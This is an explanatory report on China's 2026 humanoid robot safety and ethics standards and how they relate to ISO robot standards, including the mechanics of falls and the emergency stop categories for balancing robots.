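# Safety and human-robot interaction requirements in China's 2026 humanoid robot standards

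## How robot safety standards work and why humanoid robots do not fit them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, usually with two arms, a head and either two legs or a wheeled base, and works in places designed for people. China began building a national set of standards for these robots in 2026. On 28 February, a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a plan for the standards the field needs, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Standards that set actual limits followed during the year, though work on some had started before the plan was released. They add to older robot safety standards, most of them international, that were developed for other kinds of machines.

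Definitions of the humanoid still vary. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), an MIIT draft guideline of August 2026 describes humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, stresses human-like looks and surroundings made for humans. In a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the federation put worldwide sales of full-size humanoids (above 140 cm) at about 7,000 in 2025. It added that most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Embodied AI is a wider term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a humanoid,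 a four-legged robot or a single arm.

### Hazards, risks and protective measures

A hazard is anything about a robot that could cause harm. For example, a robot arm that loads metal parts into a press could strike a passing worker, trap a hand against the press or let a part fly out of its gripper. The risk from each hazard combines how bad the injury could be with how likely it is. In a risk assessment, an engineer lists the hazards, estimates each risk from facts such as the arm's speed and how often people come near it, and decides which risks are too high. A protective measure is any step that reduces a risk.

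Designers reduce risk in a set order. They first change the machine, for example by fitting a weaker motor, rounding its edges or widening the gap between arm and press so that no hand can get stuck there. For the risks that remain, they add guards and protective functions, such as a fence with a gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it. Warnings come last and include labels, signal lights, a manual and training. The machine comes first because an arm with a weak motor cannot hit hard whatever anybody does, whereas a worker in a hurry can defeat a gate switch, and a warning helps only people who read it and act on it. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, follows the same order, with requirements for inherently safe design, "protective measures" (here in the narrower sense of guards and protective functions)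 and information for use.

The gate switch protects people only if the control system detects the open gate and stops the arm, even when a wire has broken or a chip has failed. Engineers call this functional safety. For an arm on a fixed base, the safe response is usually to stop the motors and apply the brakes, which hold the arm still. A two-legged robot has no such simple response, because it needs its motors to stay upright.

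### Three layers of standards, voluntary until a law or contract refers to them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) arranges machine-safety standards in three layers. Type-A standards set principles for all machinery, and the central one, ISO 12100, contains the vocabulary and the order of measures described above. Type-B standards cover one safety aspect or device used across many machines, such as safe distances or emergency stops. Type-C standards cover one type of machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, is a type-C standard for industrial robots. Where its provisions differ from those of a type-A or type-B standard, they take precedence for robots built to it. A manufacturer therefore looks for a type-C standard first. If none exists, the manufacturer has to work from the more general standards and its own risk assessment,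 with no agreed figures for that kind of machine. A type-B standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a working draft in April 2026.

None of these standards is binding by itself, but a buyer can make one binding by writing it into a purchase contract, and a legislature can do so by referring to it in law. National bodies also adopt ISO texts as their own. The previous edition of ISO 10218 became R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). In the European Union, a manufacturer that meets the normative clauses of ISO 13482 gains a "presumption of conformity" with the matching legal requirements, according to a notice in the standard's European edition. This applies once the EU has cited the standard in its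 Official Journal and at least one member state has adopted it. The standard remains voluntary, since the manufacturer may prove compliance in some other way, but following it is usually easier.

### What the main robot standards cover

The ISO standards closest to humanoids divide robots by workplace and by how they move. ISO 10218 has two parts. The first covers the industrial robot itself, which ISO treats as partly completed machinery. The second, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished application with its tools and safeguards. Both parts assume a workplace that is closed to the public and admits only working adults.

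ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition focuses on three types of personal care robot. The draft of its successor, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, expands the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use.

Machines that travel through factories and warehouses have separate standards. ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), covers driverless trucks such as automated guided vehicles. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would cover industrial robots that stay balanced only through active control and may become unstable when power fails. ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, according to the proposal for the draft, which the MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, published in 2025.

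| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Edition or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robots, their applications and robot cells | Service robots, consumer products, hazards of moving about on a mobile platform | Third edition (part 1) and second edition (part 2), both February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots, person carriers | Industrial and medical robots, toys, robots faster than 20 km/h | First edition, February 2014; ISO had a second edition in its approval phase in June 2026 |
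| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems | Robots with actively controlled stability, according to the MTA notice | Second edition, June 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged, wheeled and other industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Non-industrial places; robots whose travel an operator alone controls | Committee draft, under consultation in June 2026 |

ISO's robotics committee is divided the same way, with separate working groups for the safety of industrial robots, service robots, industrial mobile robots and dynamically stable robots. Another planned ISO standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots — Part 1*, excludes driverless trucks and balancing robots because other documents cover them.

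### Where a humanoid falls between them

If a factory replaces the arm at a press with a two-legged humanoid, ISO 10218 can cover the robot's arms but not its walking, because ISO 10218-2 excludes mobility hazards when a robot or manipulator is part of a mobile platform. Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on the article in The Robot Report, likewise wrote that humanoids can now count as industrial robots but that the standard will not govern the hazards of their movement from place to place. If the owner later moves the unmodified robot to a hotel lobby, ISO 10218 stops applying altogether because the public has access there. In a private home, the relevant standard is ISO 13482.

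The proposal for ISO 25785-1 is based on this argument. According to the MTA's notice, ISO had no safety standard for industrial balancing robots, either published or in development, although companies were already using such robots at their sites. According to the proposal, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. People who want a new standard have a reason to exaggerate the gap, but the published scopes of ISO 10218-2 and ISO 13482 match the proposal's descriptions of them.

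A study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association, found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or statically stable (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). A wheeled cart is statically stable because its centre of mass stays above its support polygon, the area marked out by its points of contact with the ground. That area hardly changes, so the cart stays upright when switched off. A walking robot's support polygon changes with every step, and the robot stays up only while its controller keeps working. The average humanoid in the group's market survey was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, and the group warned that a serious failure could make such a robot fall on a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

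Balance is one part of the mismatch. Another is that humanoids, as Prather and Keller describe them, combine characteristics of nearly every existing category of robot, so the relevant standards depend on the job. Their table of uses lists ISO 10218 and its companion on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, for warehouse work, ISO 13482 and an IEEE standard for a reception desk, and both ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 for facility maintenance. The kinds of risk also depend on the job. At the reception desk, the group rates physical danger as manageable and worries more about visitors trusting the robot too much and about what happens to their data. In care for elderly people, it adds emotional dependence to the physical risks of close contact. The standards for industrial arms had little need to cover these non-physical risks.

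Learned software also makes a humanoid's movements harder to predict. The engineer who assessed the press-loading arm knew its programmed path and could measure its reach and speed. A humanoid that chooses its movements with a neural network may act differently whenever the room changes, so nobody can list all its movements in advance. The usual remedy is a separate protective function that stops the machine whatever the main software does, but this is harder to apply to a robot that may fall when it stops.

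The IEEE group's report is a set of expert judgements and recommendations, and Prather works for ASTM International, which develops standards. However, an academic review reached a similar conclusion. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standardisation or social and ethical questions. The International Federation of Robotics also lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use, along with high training and maintenance costs and a weak business case.

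The general principles of ISO 12100 still apply to humanoids, as they do to other machinery, and Prather and Keller accept that existing guidance can handle some uses. Manufacturers mainly lack an agreed way to show that a balancing machine is safe enough around people. ISO 25785-1 should supply part of it. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from the equipment supplier Novanta, dates the start of that work to July 2025 and gives it a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The draft covers only factory use. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, so some of the teleoperated humanoids now at work may fall outside it even in a factory.

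There is also disagreement about whether humanoids should have their own standards. The classification chapter in the IEEE report tries to define "humanoid robot" but does not reach a definition, because any precise list of features (two legs, a head, a certain height) excluded machines that plainly belonged, and a loose definition included almost everything. It recommends sorting all robots by structure, behaviour and use, with humanoids as one case among many. MIIT instead treats humanoids as a class with its own family of standards. This makes it easier to put the rules on falls, contact, data and emotional influence in one place, but it also leads to arguments over which machines belong to the class.

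### The kinds of Chinese standard

The legal force of a Chinese standard depends first on its type. Products must by law meet mandatory national standards, marked GB, and can be kept off the Chinese market if they don't. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary unless a law, a contract or the terms of a tender make them binding, so a GB/T standard on humanoids has roughly the same standing as an ISO standard. Ministries also issue industry standards for single sectors, which are normally voluntary.

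On 2 December 2026 MIIT announced a consultation on a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), adds that the ministry is consulting at the same time on eight other plans for mandatory standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids and one on their mechanical safety. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and covers only the plans to write these standards, so although the standards would be mandatory, manufacturers do not have to comply with any of the three on humanoids yet.

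## What the February 2026 system contains and what legal force it has

On 28 February 2026, China released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition). In Chinese practice, a standard system is an official plan that sorts the standards a field needs into categories. This one guides the people who draft those standards. It places no duties on manufacturers, so a robot cannot be tested for compliance with it.

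### The release and the six parts

MIIT set up its technical committee on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, MIIT/TC8, in December 2025. The committee presented the system at its first annual meeting, in Beijing. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industry users helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). An editor's note in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) calls the system China's first top-level framework for the whole humanoid industry chain.

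The full text does not appear to be public. Official summaries and interviews with committee members give a sentence or two on each part, and they do not list the subdivisions of the safety part. The fullest summary comes from Xia and Hu (2026), in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*, a report for China Central Television:

- Basic commonality covers general standards that guide the rest of the field.
- Brain-like and intelligent computing covers the robot's "big brain" and "small brain" (in Chinese industry usage, roughly the software that plans and the software that controls movement). It includes the handling of data and the training and deployment of models.
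- Limbs and components covers torsos, arms, legs and dexterous hands, along with modules for actuation, sensing and communication.
- Complete machines and systems covers the assembled robot, its system software and the fit between software and hardware.
- Application covers development, operation and maintenance in particular settings.
- Safety and ethics applies to the whole life cycle of the robot.

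These parts overlap. Suppose a humanoid hands a cup of tea to an elderly woman at home. The robot's hand falls under limbs and components, the software that recognises her reach falls under brain-like computing, and home care is an application. The risk of scalding her falls under safety and ethics, but a drafter could reasonably cover it under any of the other headings. One of the national standards announced in October 2026 mainly covers how well a robot moves, but it also includes a suggested top speed near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Anyone looking for safety limits therefore has to search the technical standards too.

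At the same meeting the committee published a list of priority projects and two initiatives, one on managing the identity of humanoid robots and one on the safe development of the industry. The list had 52 standards, according to *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

### What the safety part covers

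Liang Liang, the committee's secretary-general and a deputy chair, told the Global Times that the safety part covers the physical body, networks and data, intelligent behaviour and ethical governance, over the whole life cycle (Chen Zishuai, *加速技术迭代，筑牢安全底线*, 2026). Liang did not define the four subjects. The first presumably includes falls, crushing and electric shock, and the second includes hacking and leaks of personal data. Intelligent behaviour would cover a robot whose hardware works but whose software chooses a dangerous action. Ethical governance would cover harms such as emotional dependence, which can occur without a fault in the machine.

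Liang justified the part on safety, ethical and commercial grounds. Safety comes first because humanoids will enter homes and have frequent close contact with their users, and large-scale use will raise social and ethical problems. Common safety rules should also reassure buyers who worry about compliance, which would remove an obstacle to sales. A rule that prevents accidents that would frighten buyers away serves both safety and sales, but the two can conflict when a rule makes the robot slower or more expensive.

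Ethics had a smaller place in the committee's original plans. MIIT's founding proposal for the committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, divided the field into five parts: basic commonality, safety, complete machines and key technologies, components and assemblies, and application. Ethics appeared only in the work plan, which listed safety and ethics standards among the subjects for early study. The proposal covered only humanoid robots, but the committee MIIT created also covers embodied intelligence. By February 2026 the plan had gained a part on brain-like and intelligent computing, and the safety part had been renamed "safety and ethics".

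The new title lets drafters include rules on matters such as emotional dependence, which a traditional machine-safety standard would leave out. It may also make the part harder to manage, because engineers can't test emotional dependence on a rig as they can the force of a collision, and the two subjects need different experts. MIIT/TC8's six working groups nearly match the six parts of the system, but the one that matches safety and ethics is called just the safety group.

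### Active and passive safety

Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the committee's secretariat, gave a further account of its safety work in an interview with Yang (2026) during a "standards week" in Shaoxing in July 2026. The committee's guiding idea is to combine "active safety" with "passive safety". Its planned standards would cover development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement, and aim to let people identify risks, constrain the robot's behaviour and trace responsibility. Yin presented the framework as research in progress, so it has no legal force.

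Yin did not define either term, and the committee does not appear to have published a definition. In car engineering, active safety prevents a crash, as automatic braking does, while passive safety reduces injuries when a crash happens, as an airbag does. If the committee means the same, a humanoid's ability to detect a child and slow down would be active safety, and soft padding on its arms would be passive safety. Yin also spoke of "active/passive" technical means of protection, which fits this reading but does not confirm it.

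A standard that used the labels "active safety" and "passive safety" without defining them could leave it unclear what evidence a manufacturer must provide. For example, a humanoid that has lost its balance might bend its knees and turn away from a bystander as it falls. The fall has already begun, which suggests passive safety, but the movement needs working sensors, motors and software, which suggests active safety. The manufacturer would have to show that this function still works when something in the control system has failed, whereas padding needs no such proof.

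The distinction between active and passive safety also differs from the order of measures in ISO 12100. That order puts changes to the machine itself, such as padding and light arms, before protective functions such as automatic slowing, so a manufacturer should not rely on a sensor where a lighter arm would have removed the danger. To "combine" active and passive safety does not rank them. The committee may intend to keep ISO's order inside its framework, but Yin did not mention it.

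By including training, the system goes further than the usual assessment of a finished machine. A model that learned to carry boxes in an empty warehouse may behave badly in a crowded kitchen, and an inspector who checks only the motors and the emergency stop would miss the cause. Standards on training could require a manufacturer to record the data it used and the conditions in which it tested the trained model.

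### From a plan to standards

The February 2026 system came from a technical committee, which drafts and manages standards but does not put them into force. MIIT publishes industry standards, and the State Administration for Market Regulation approves national ones. The system is a plan, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it, even if a ministry had issued it.

The system mainly affects which standards get written, and when. According to Liang, it provides a fast track for urgently needed standards and a mechanism for regular updates. Yin said speed is needed because humanoid technology changes by the month or even the week, while technology in older industries changes over years. The committee therefore wants companies to begin preparing standards while still developing prototypes, and to apply the standards when mass production starts. Companies that help prepare the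 standards will know the likely requirements early.

Yin also said that the voluntary standards companies follow are practical, solve a problem and raise efficiency. A common connector for robot joints fits that description well, because a supplier can sell the same joint to several manufacturers. A limit on speed near people is less likely to meet these criteria, because the manufacturer has to accept slower work while much of the benefit goes to bystanders who did not buy the robot. This is a good reason to make some safety standards mandatory, and Yin said that the committee was speeding up work on mandatory standards for product safety, the ethics of algorithms and data privacy.

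Other committees are also developing standards in this field, so a manufacturer that followed only MIIT/TC8 would miss some of them. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which has experts on MIIT/TC8, also runs the secretariats of national committees on AI, data and cybersecurity. SESEC lists two of the AI committee's projects on embodied intelligence. One, on trustworthiness, is still being drafted, and the other, on grading intelligence, has been cancelled. In November MIIT published a separate grading standard for humanoids, which MIIT/TC8 manages. Securities Times' *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* reports that drafting of a series of national standards on test methods for humanoids began in August 2026.

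### Documents issued or proposed in 2026

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Issuer | Status | Force on manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The February 2026 system | MIIT/TC8 | Released | None; guides drafting |
| June | Plans for industry standards on humanoids in substations and appliance factories, after-sales service and other subjects | MIIT | Proposed for comment in June | None yet; industry standards are normally voluntary |
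| July | Safety framework combining active and passive safety | MIIT/TC8 | Presented as research in progress | None |
| 25 August | Draft guideline for a national humanoid standard system | MIIT | Comments closed on 23 September; no final version appears to be public | None; would guide drafting |
| 15 October | Six national standards: five on technical requirements, one on simulation test platforms | State Administration for Market Regulation | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 | Voluntary (GB/T) |
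| 16 November | Five industry standards, SJ/T 12353 to 12357 | MIIT, Announcement No. 30 | In force since publication | Voluntary |
| 30 November | Ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots | Ministry of Science and Technology | Published | None; for researchers' reference |
| 2 December | Plans for nine mandatory national standards, at least three of them on humanoids | MIIT | Proposed; comments open from 3 to 9 December | None yet; would bind by law once in force |

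None of these documents by itself legally binds a humanoid manufacturer today. Manufacturers must still comply with laws that cover all products or all personal data, and with any of their contracts that refer to a voluntary standard. For a voluntary standard, "in force" means that the text is valid and buyers, testers and authorities can refer to it. The five industry standards of November are already in force, and the six national standards will come into force in April 2027 but remain voluntary.

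The August guideline would repeat the committee's plan at ministry level. It has the same six parts and adds targets of at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. Xinhua reported that more than 100 standards on humanoids were already in development or early study in China and abroad, so there is no shortage of projects. The number of standards is also a poor measure of safety, since a standard for a cable connector counts as much as one for falls.

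The application part could contain standards like the one planned in June, which would set technical requirements for two-legged robots that inspect electrical substations and rules for managing their use. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 per cent of the inspection points in substations, according to 周 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*, and two-legged robots could reach more of them.

### The October standards began before the system

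The October standards are China's first national standards for humanoids, but they did not result from the February 2026 system. The Beijing News' *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported in April 2025 that five of the six, the series on technical requirements, had been approved for drafting. MIIT/TC8 did not exist until eight months later, so a different committee must have been in charge at the start. The drafters may have later adjusted their texts to the new plan, but the standards are still poor evidence of how quickly the system produces results, because most of them had been under way for ten months when the system was released.

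All six standards take effect on 1 April 2027, according to China Central Television's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). The series covers general matters, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the second part as GB/T 48317.2—2026, and GB/T marks a recommended standard. RFID World's trade report *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) also describes all six as recommended.

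Press coverage can make these standards sound stricter than they are. Beijing Daily called the suggested speed near people a safety "red line", although the figure is a recommendation in a voluntary standard. Chinese standards mark requirements with 应 ("shall") and recommendations with 宜 ("should"). A product must meet the requirements for its maker to claim conformity, but it can miss the recommendations. In the motion-control standard, the time the robot takes to compute a whole-body movement "shall" not exceed a set limit, whereas each joint's control cycle only "should" stay below one.

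MIIT/TC8 manages the five industry standards that MIIT published in November. Cnfol's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) lists their subjects as training grounds, training data, levels of intelligence, electrically driven joints and dexterous hands. Some contain safety provisions, such as those on protection at training grounds and data security, but none is mainly about the safety of people near a working robot. The new committee's first standards thus mostly cover components, measurement and training, where common rules also save companies money.

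### Ethics guidelines from another ministry

The guidelines of 30 November are separate from MIIT's standard system. The AI ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote them, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published them. They apply to the research and development of intelligent robots in general and clarify what "intelligent robot", "embodied intelligence" and "human–robot interaction" mean, according to Wen (2026), *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*.

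Some of the guidelines are worded strictly, such as the rule that robots must not hide that they are machines, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). However, the guidelines are for research institutions and researchers to consult, as Gu (2026) reported in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*. They also tell researchers to follow existing laws, which bind regardless of the guidelines. A company could break a guideline without breaking the law, unless a law contained the same rule.

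### The nine proposals for mandatory standards

Two days later MIIT proposed a mandatory standard that would cover some of the same subjects. The planned standard, on the ethical design of humanoids, would also require robots to identify themselves as robots, according to 周 and 张. Unlike the guidelines, it would apply to products and be legally binding.

An annex to MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) lists all nine projects. The notice's main text names only the one on the electrical safety of humanoids, and 周 and 张 name two more, on mechanical safety and ethical design. Neither text shows whether the other six concern humanoids, or even robots, so neither supports the claim that there are nine mandatory humanoid standards.

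All nine projects are still proposals to start drafting, so manufacturers have no agreed text to follow. Anyone who objects to a proposal can send a form to MIIT's science and technology department during the consultation. The summary of the ethics project describes what the standard is meant to contain, but drafters can still change or drop any of it.

In 2026, the Standardization Administration of China issued plans for a separate batch of 29 mandatory standards, including one on the safe use of AI agents (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). It instructed the responsible departments and committees to organise drafting, seek comments and carry out a technical review. If the humanoid projects follow this path, the agency will first have to issue their plans, and the public will then be able to comment on draft text. A standard can get a date from which products must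 comply only after review and approval.

The choice of subjects partly shows what the committee regards as urgent. Electrical and mechanical safety are the traditional core of machine safety. Ethical design had no part of its own in the founding proposal, but it is now among the first humanoid subjects for which MIIT has proposed mandatory rules.

### Who writes the standards

MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* contains 76 names. The chair is Xie Shaofeng of MIIT. The five deputy chairs are Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional society that hosts the secretariat; Jiang Lei and Xiong Youjun of humanoid innovation centres in Shanghai and Beijing; Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree; and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of its competitor AgiBot.

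Thirty-five of the 76 members work for commercial companies, including robot makers, parts suppliers and technology firms. Another five come from innovation centres organised as companies, giving businesses a small majority of 40. Universities have 14 seats, and most of the rest belong to research institutes and state bodies. Some of the companies, such as China Southern Power Grid and the retailer JD.com, are likely users of humanoids. The list includes no consumer association, trade union, hospital or care provider, although elderly care is one of the uses that would bring humanoids closest to vulnerable people.

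Makers with seats on the committee may write rules that suit themselves. A company with a heavy robot has a reason to argue for generous limits on contact force, and a large company may prefer an expensive test that start-ups cannot afford. The business newspaper Yicai touched on part of this concern in an editorial on the August draft, *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026). It asked for more emphasis on safety and ethics and warned companies against publicity stunts that break the rules and harm the whole industry. It did not object to makers' seats on the committee, and it expected common standards to push out weaker companies faster. By Yicai's count, China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, most of which cannot have a seat.

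The case for involving the makers is that they know things few outsiders do. Chen Zishuai reported an example that Chen Jianyu, the founder of the robot maker Robotera and a member of the committee, gave on the day of the February meeting. A few robots in one batch walked badly, and after a long search the cause turned out to be glue that a worker had applied poorly while assembling a motor. A regulator with no experience of production would be unlikely to think of a rule on glue. Peng also said that touch matters in almost 80 per cent of the industrial tasks that people do well and ordinary automation does badly, and that the lack of a standard approach to touch sensors is holding robots back.

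The October standards offer a small test of both views. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which builds humanoids itself, led the drafting of the motion-control part. The standard sets a minimum steady walking speed of 1 metre per second on flat ground, while the centre's own Tiangong Ultra robot has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Sprinting and steady walking are different tests, but the centre clearly helped to set a threshold that its own robot could easily meet. E Lei, who is responsible for standards there, told Beijing Daily that the figures are a "floor", not a ceiling, and that they came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. A low floor is reasonable for a first voluntary standard on performance, but it would be more worrying in a mandatory standard on injuries.

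Makers' expertise is most useful for questions of fact, such as how hard a given arm hits, how often a joint fails and how a laboratory can measure either. It cannot determine how much risk a child or a care-home resident should have to accept, and the people at risk have at least as good a claim to be heard on that question. MIIT's chairmanship and the technical review of national standards provide some check on the makers, but neither gives those people a vote. Outsiders can take part mainly through public comment. The present round lasts seven days and covers only whether to start the projects, so the later round on the drafts will matter more to consumer groups and care providers who want to dispute a limit.

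## Falls, emergency stops, and electrical and battery hazards

Two of the three mandatory standards that MIIT proposed for humanoids in December 2026 concern mechanical and electrical safety. An emergency stop involves both, because the button acts on the electrical supply, which may make a balancing robot fall. Until these standards and ISO's draft for balancing robots are finished, manufacturers must decide for themselves how a humanoid should stop.

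### Why cutting power can make a humanoid fall

A factory arm stays still after an emergency stop because springs push its brakes shut, which needs no electricity, and bolts hold its base to the floor. On a standing two-legged robot, cutting the power has a different result:

1. Before the stop, the robot's centre of mass is at about hip height, above two small feet. The body sways all the time, and the controller corrects each sway by changing the torque at the ankles or taking a step. If the knees are bent, their motors also carry much of the robot's weight.
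2. The stop cuts the supply to the motors, and the corrections end.
3. If the joints have no brakes, the knees and hips give way and the robot slumps. Friction in the gears slows it a little, but an object in free fall drops 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds, so a person standing close has almost no time to react.
4. If the joints have brakes, the legs lock and the robot becomes a statue. It stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet and nearly still. In the middle of a step that is rarely the case, and the robot tips over in one piece.

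Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor-written trade article, warns that a robot's fall after an emergency stop could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The vendor has an interest in presenting the problem as hard, but simple mechanics supports the warning.

The energy of a fall comes from the robot's height. A robot of mass *m* whose centre of mass drops by a height *h* releases *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60 kg robot and a drop of 0.8 m:

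60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 470 joules

The energy of walking is ½*mv*². At 0.5 m/s, the top speed that China's motion-control standard suggests near people, the same robot carries:

½ × 60 kg × (0.5 m/s)² = 7.5 joules

The fall releases about 63 times as much energy, or 470 joules. The robot would have to run at almost 4 m/s (14 km/h) to carry that much energy from forward movement alone. A speed limit therefore does little to reduce the energy of a fall, which is present even when the robot stands still. Carrying a 15 kg box 1 m above the floor adds 147 joules.

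The floor and the robot's joints and frame absorb some of this energy, so not all of it reaches a person underneath. The injury also depends on which part of the robot lands on which part of the body. But a robot that falls stiffly can concentrate the blow. If it tips over like a uniform rod 1.6 m long, its head reaches the floor at about 6.9 m/s, compared with 5.6 m/s for an object dropped from 1.6 m. The surface that lands is usually hard. In the market survey by Prather and Keller's group, only two makers, 1X and Clone, covered their robots in anything other than metal alloys, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

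The group compares humanoids with collaborative robots, which are arms that work beside people without a fence. Those arms must avoid contact or limit its force, which protects people because the base stays in place. A humanoid whose arms meet the same requirement can still fall onto someone it was not touching.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. China has adopted it as a recommended standard, GB/T 5226.1. The categories apply to machines in general, and their effect on a balancing robot follows from the mechanics described above.

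| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a fixed arm | Effect on a balancing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Brakes hold the arm still | Usually slumps or topples |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has come to rest, then goes off | The arm slows under control, then the brakes hold it | Can kneel, sit or lie down first, if its sensors, software and motors still work |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has come to rest | The motors hold the arm in position | Stays standing, but can still fall or move if its controller fails |

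ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, although category 2 looks like the natural choice for a humanoid. Someone may press the button because the control system has malfunctioned, and cutting power ensures that the motors cannot start moving again. A humanoid that stands still with its motors powered may therefore satisfy the requirements for a lesser stop, such as a pause when a person walks past, but not those for a conventional emergency stop.

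That leaves category 1 as the main candidate, but the robot has to lower itself before the power goes off, and it may need the same software, sensors and motors that caused the emergency. A manufacturer can add a second, simpler controller just to lower the robot safely, with separate sensors and reserve power. This helps if the main software crashes, but not if a knee motor has burnt out, because both controllers depend on that motor.

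Suppose a humanoid's arm software fails and the robot pins a worker's forearm against a shelf. A category 0 stop removes the motor force, but the 60 kg robot may fall on the worker. A category 1 stop may drag the trapped arm down as the robot kneels, and a category 2 stop may leave the robot upright and still pushing. The best response might be to cut power to the arms while the legs keep balancing, and to lower the robot only once the worker is free. A standard would have to allow different stops for different parts of the body and specify which of them the emergency stop button triggers.

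A robot that detects a fall early has some time to act. The uniform rod from the earlier calculation takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of three degrees. In that time, a working controller might bend the knees or put out an arm. Bending the knees to lower the centre of mass from 0.8 m to 0.4 m leaves half of the original energy, about 235 joules, for any fall that follows. Lying flat leaves almost none, but it takes longer and needs free floor, which a narrow aisle or a kitchen may not have. A rule that requires only a "safe posture" would therefore leave out most of what a tester needs, namely which posture the robot must reach, how quickly, and on what kind of floor.

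Sárosi's review lists fault-tolerant control, which keeps a robot manageable after a hardware failure or during a fall, among recent research trends. Relying on it as a protective function would be risky for a standard while it is still an active research topic. Measures that work without software should come first, as ISO 12100's order requires. Whatever has failed, a 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m releases about 177 joules, less than half as much as the 60 kg robot. Padding also works with the power off. A wheeled base wide enough to be stable removes most of the fall hazard, though the robot then can't climb stairs.

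Another way to protect people from a falling robot is to keep them at a distance. A robot 1.6 m tall can reach at least 1.6 m from its feet when it topples, and further if its arms are out or it stumbles a few steps first. A factory can keep people out of that area, but a care robot has to be close to the person it is lifting out of bed. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to do this kind of lifting, and consider it beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

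### What the Chinese documents say about falls and stops

The two proposed mandatory standards are titled, in translation, *Humanoid robots — Mechanical safety requirements* and *Humanoid robots — Electrical safety requirements*. The main text of MIIT's notice gives no scope for either, and 周 and 张 describe the contents of only the ethics proposal. The titles do not restrict the standards to factories, so the standards could also cover homes and public places, where ISO 25785-1 will not apply.

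ISO 12100 is a rough guide to what the titles might include. It lists instability, crushing and moving parts as mechanical hazards, so falls belong most naturally in the mechanical standard. It lists live parts and short circuits as electrical hazards. Emergency stops are harder to place because the stop categories come from a standard on electrical equipment, but the danger to a bystander is mechanical.

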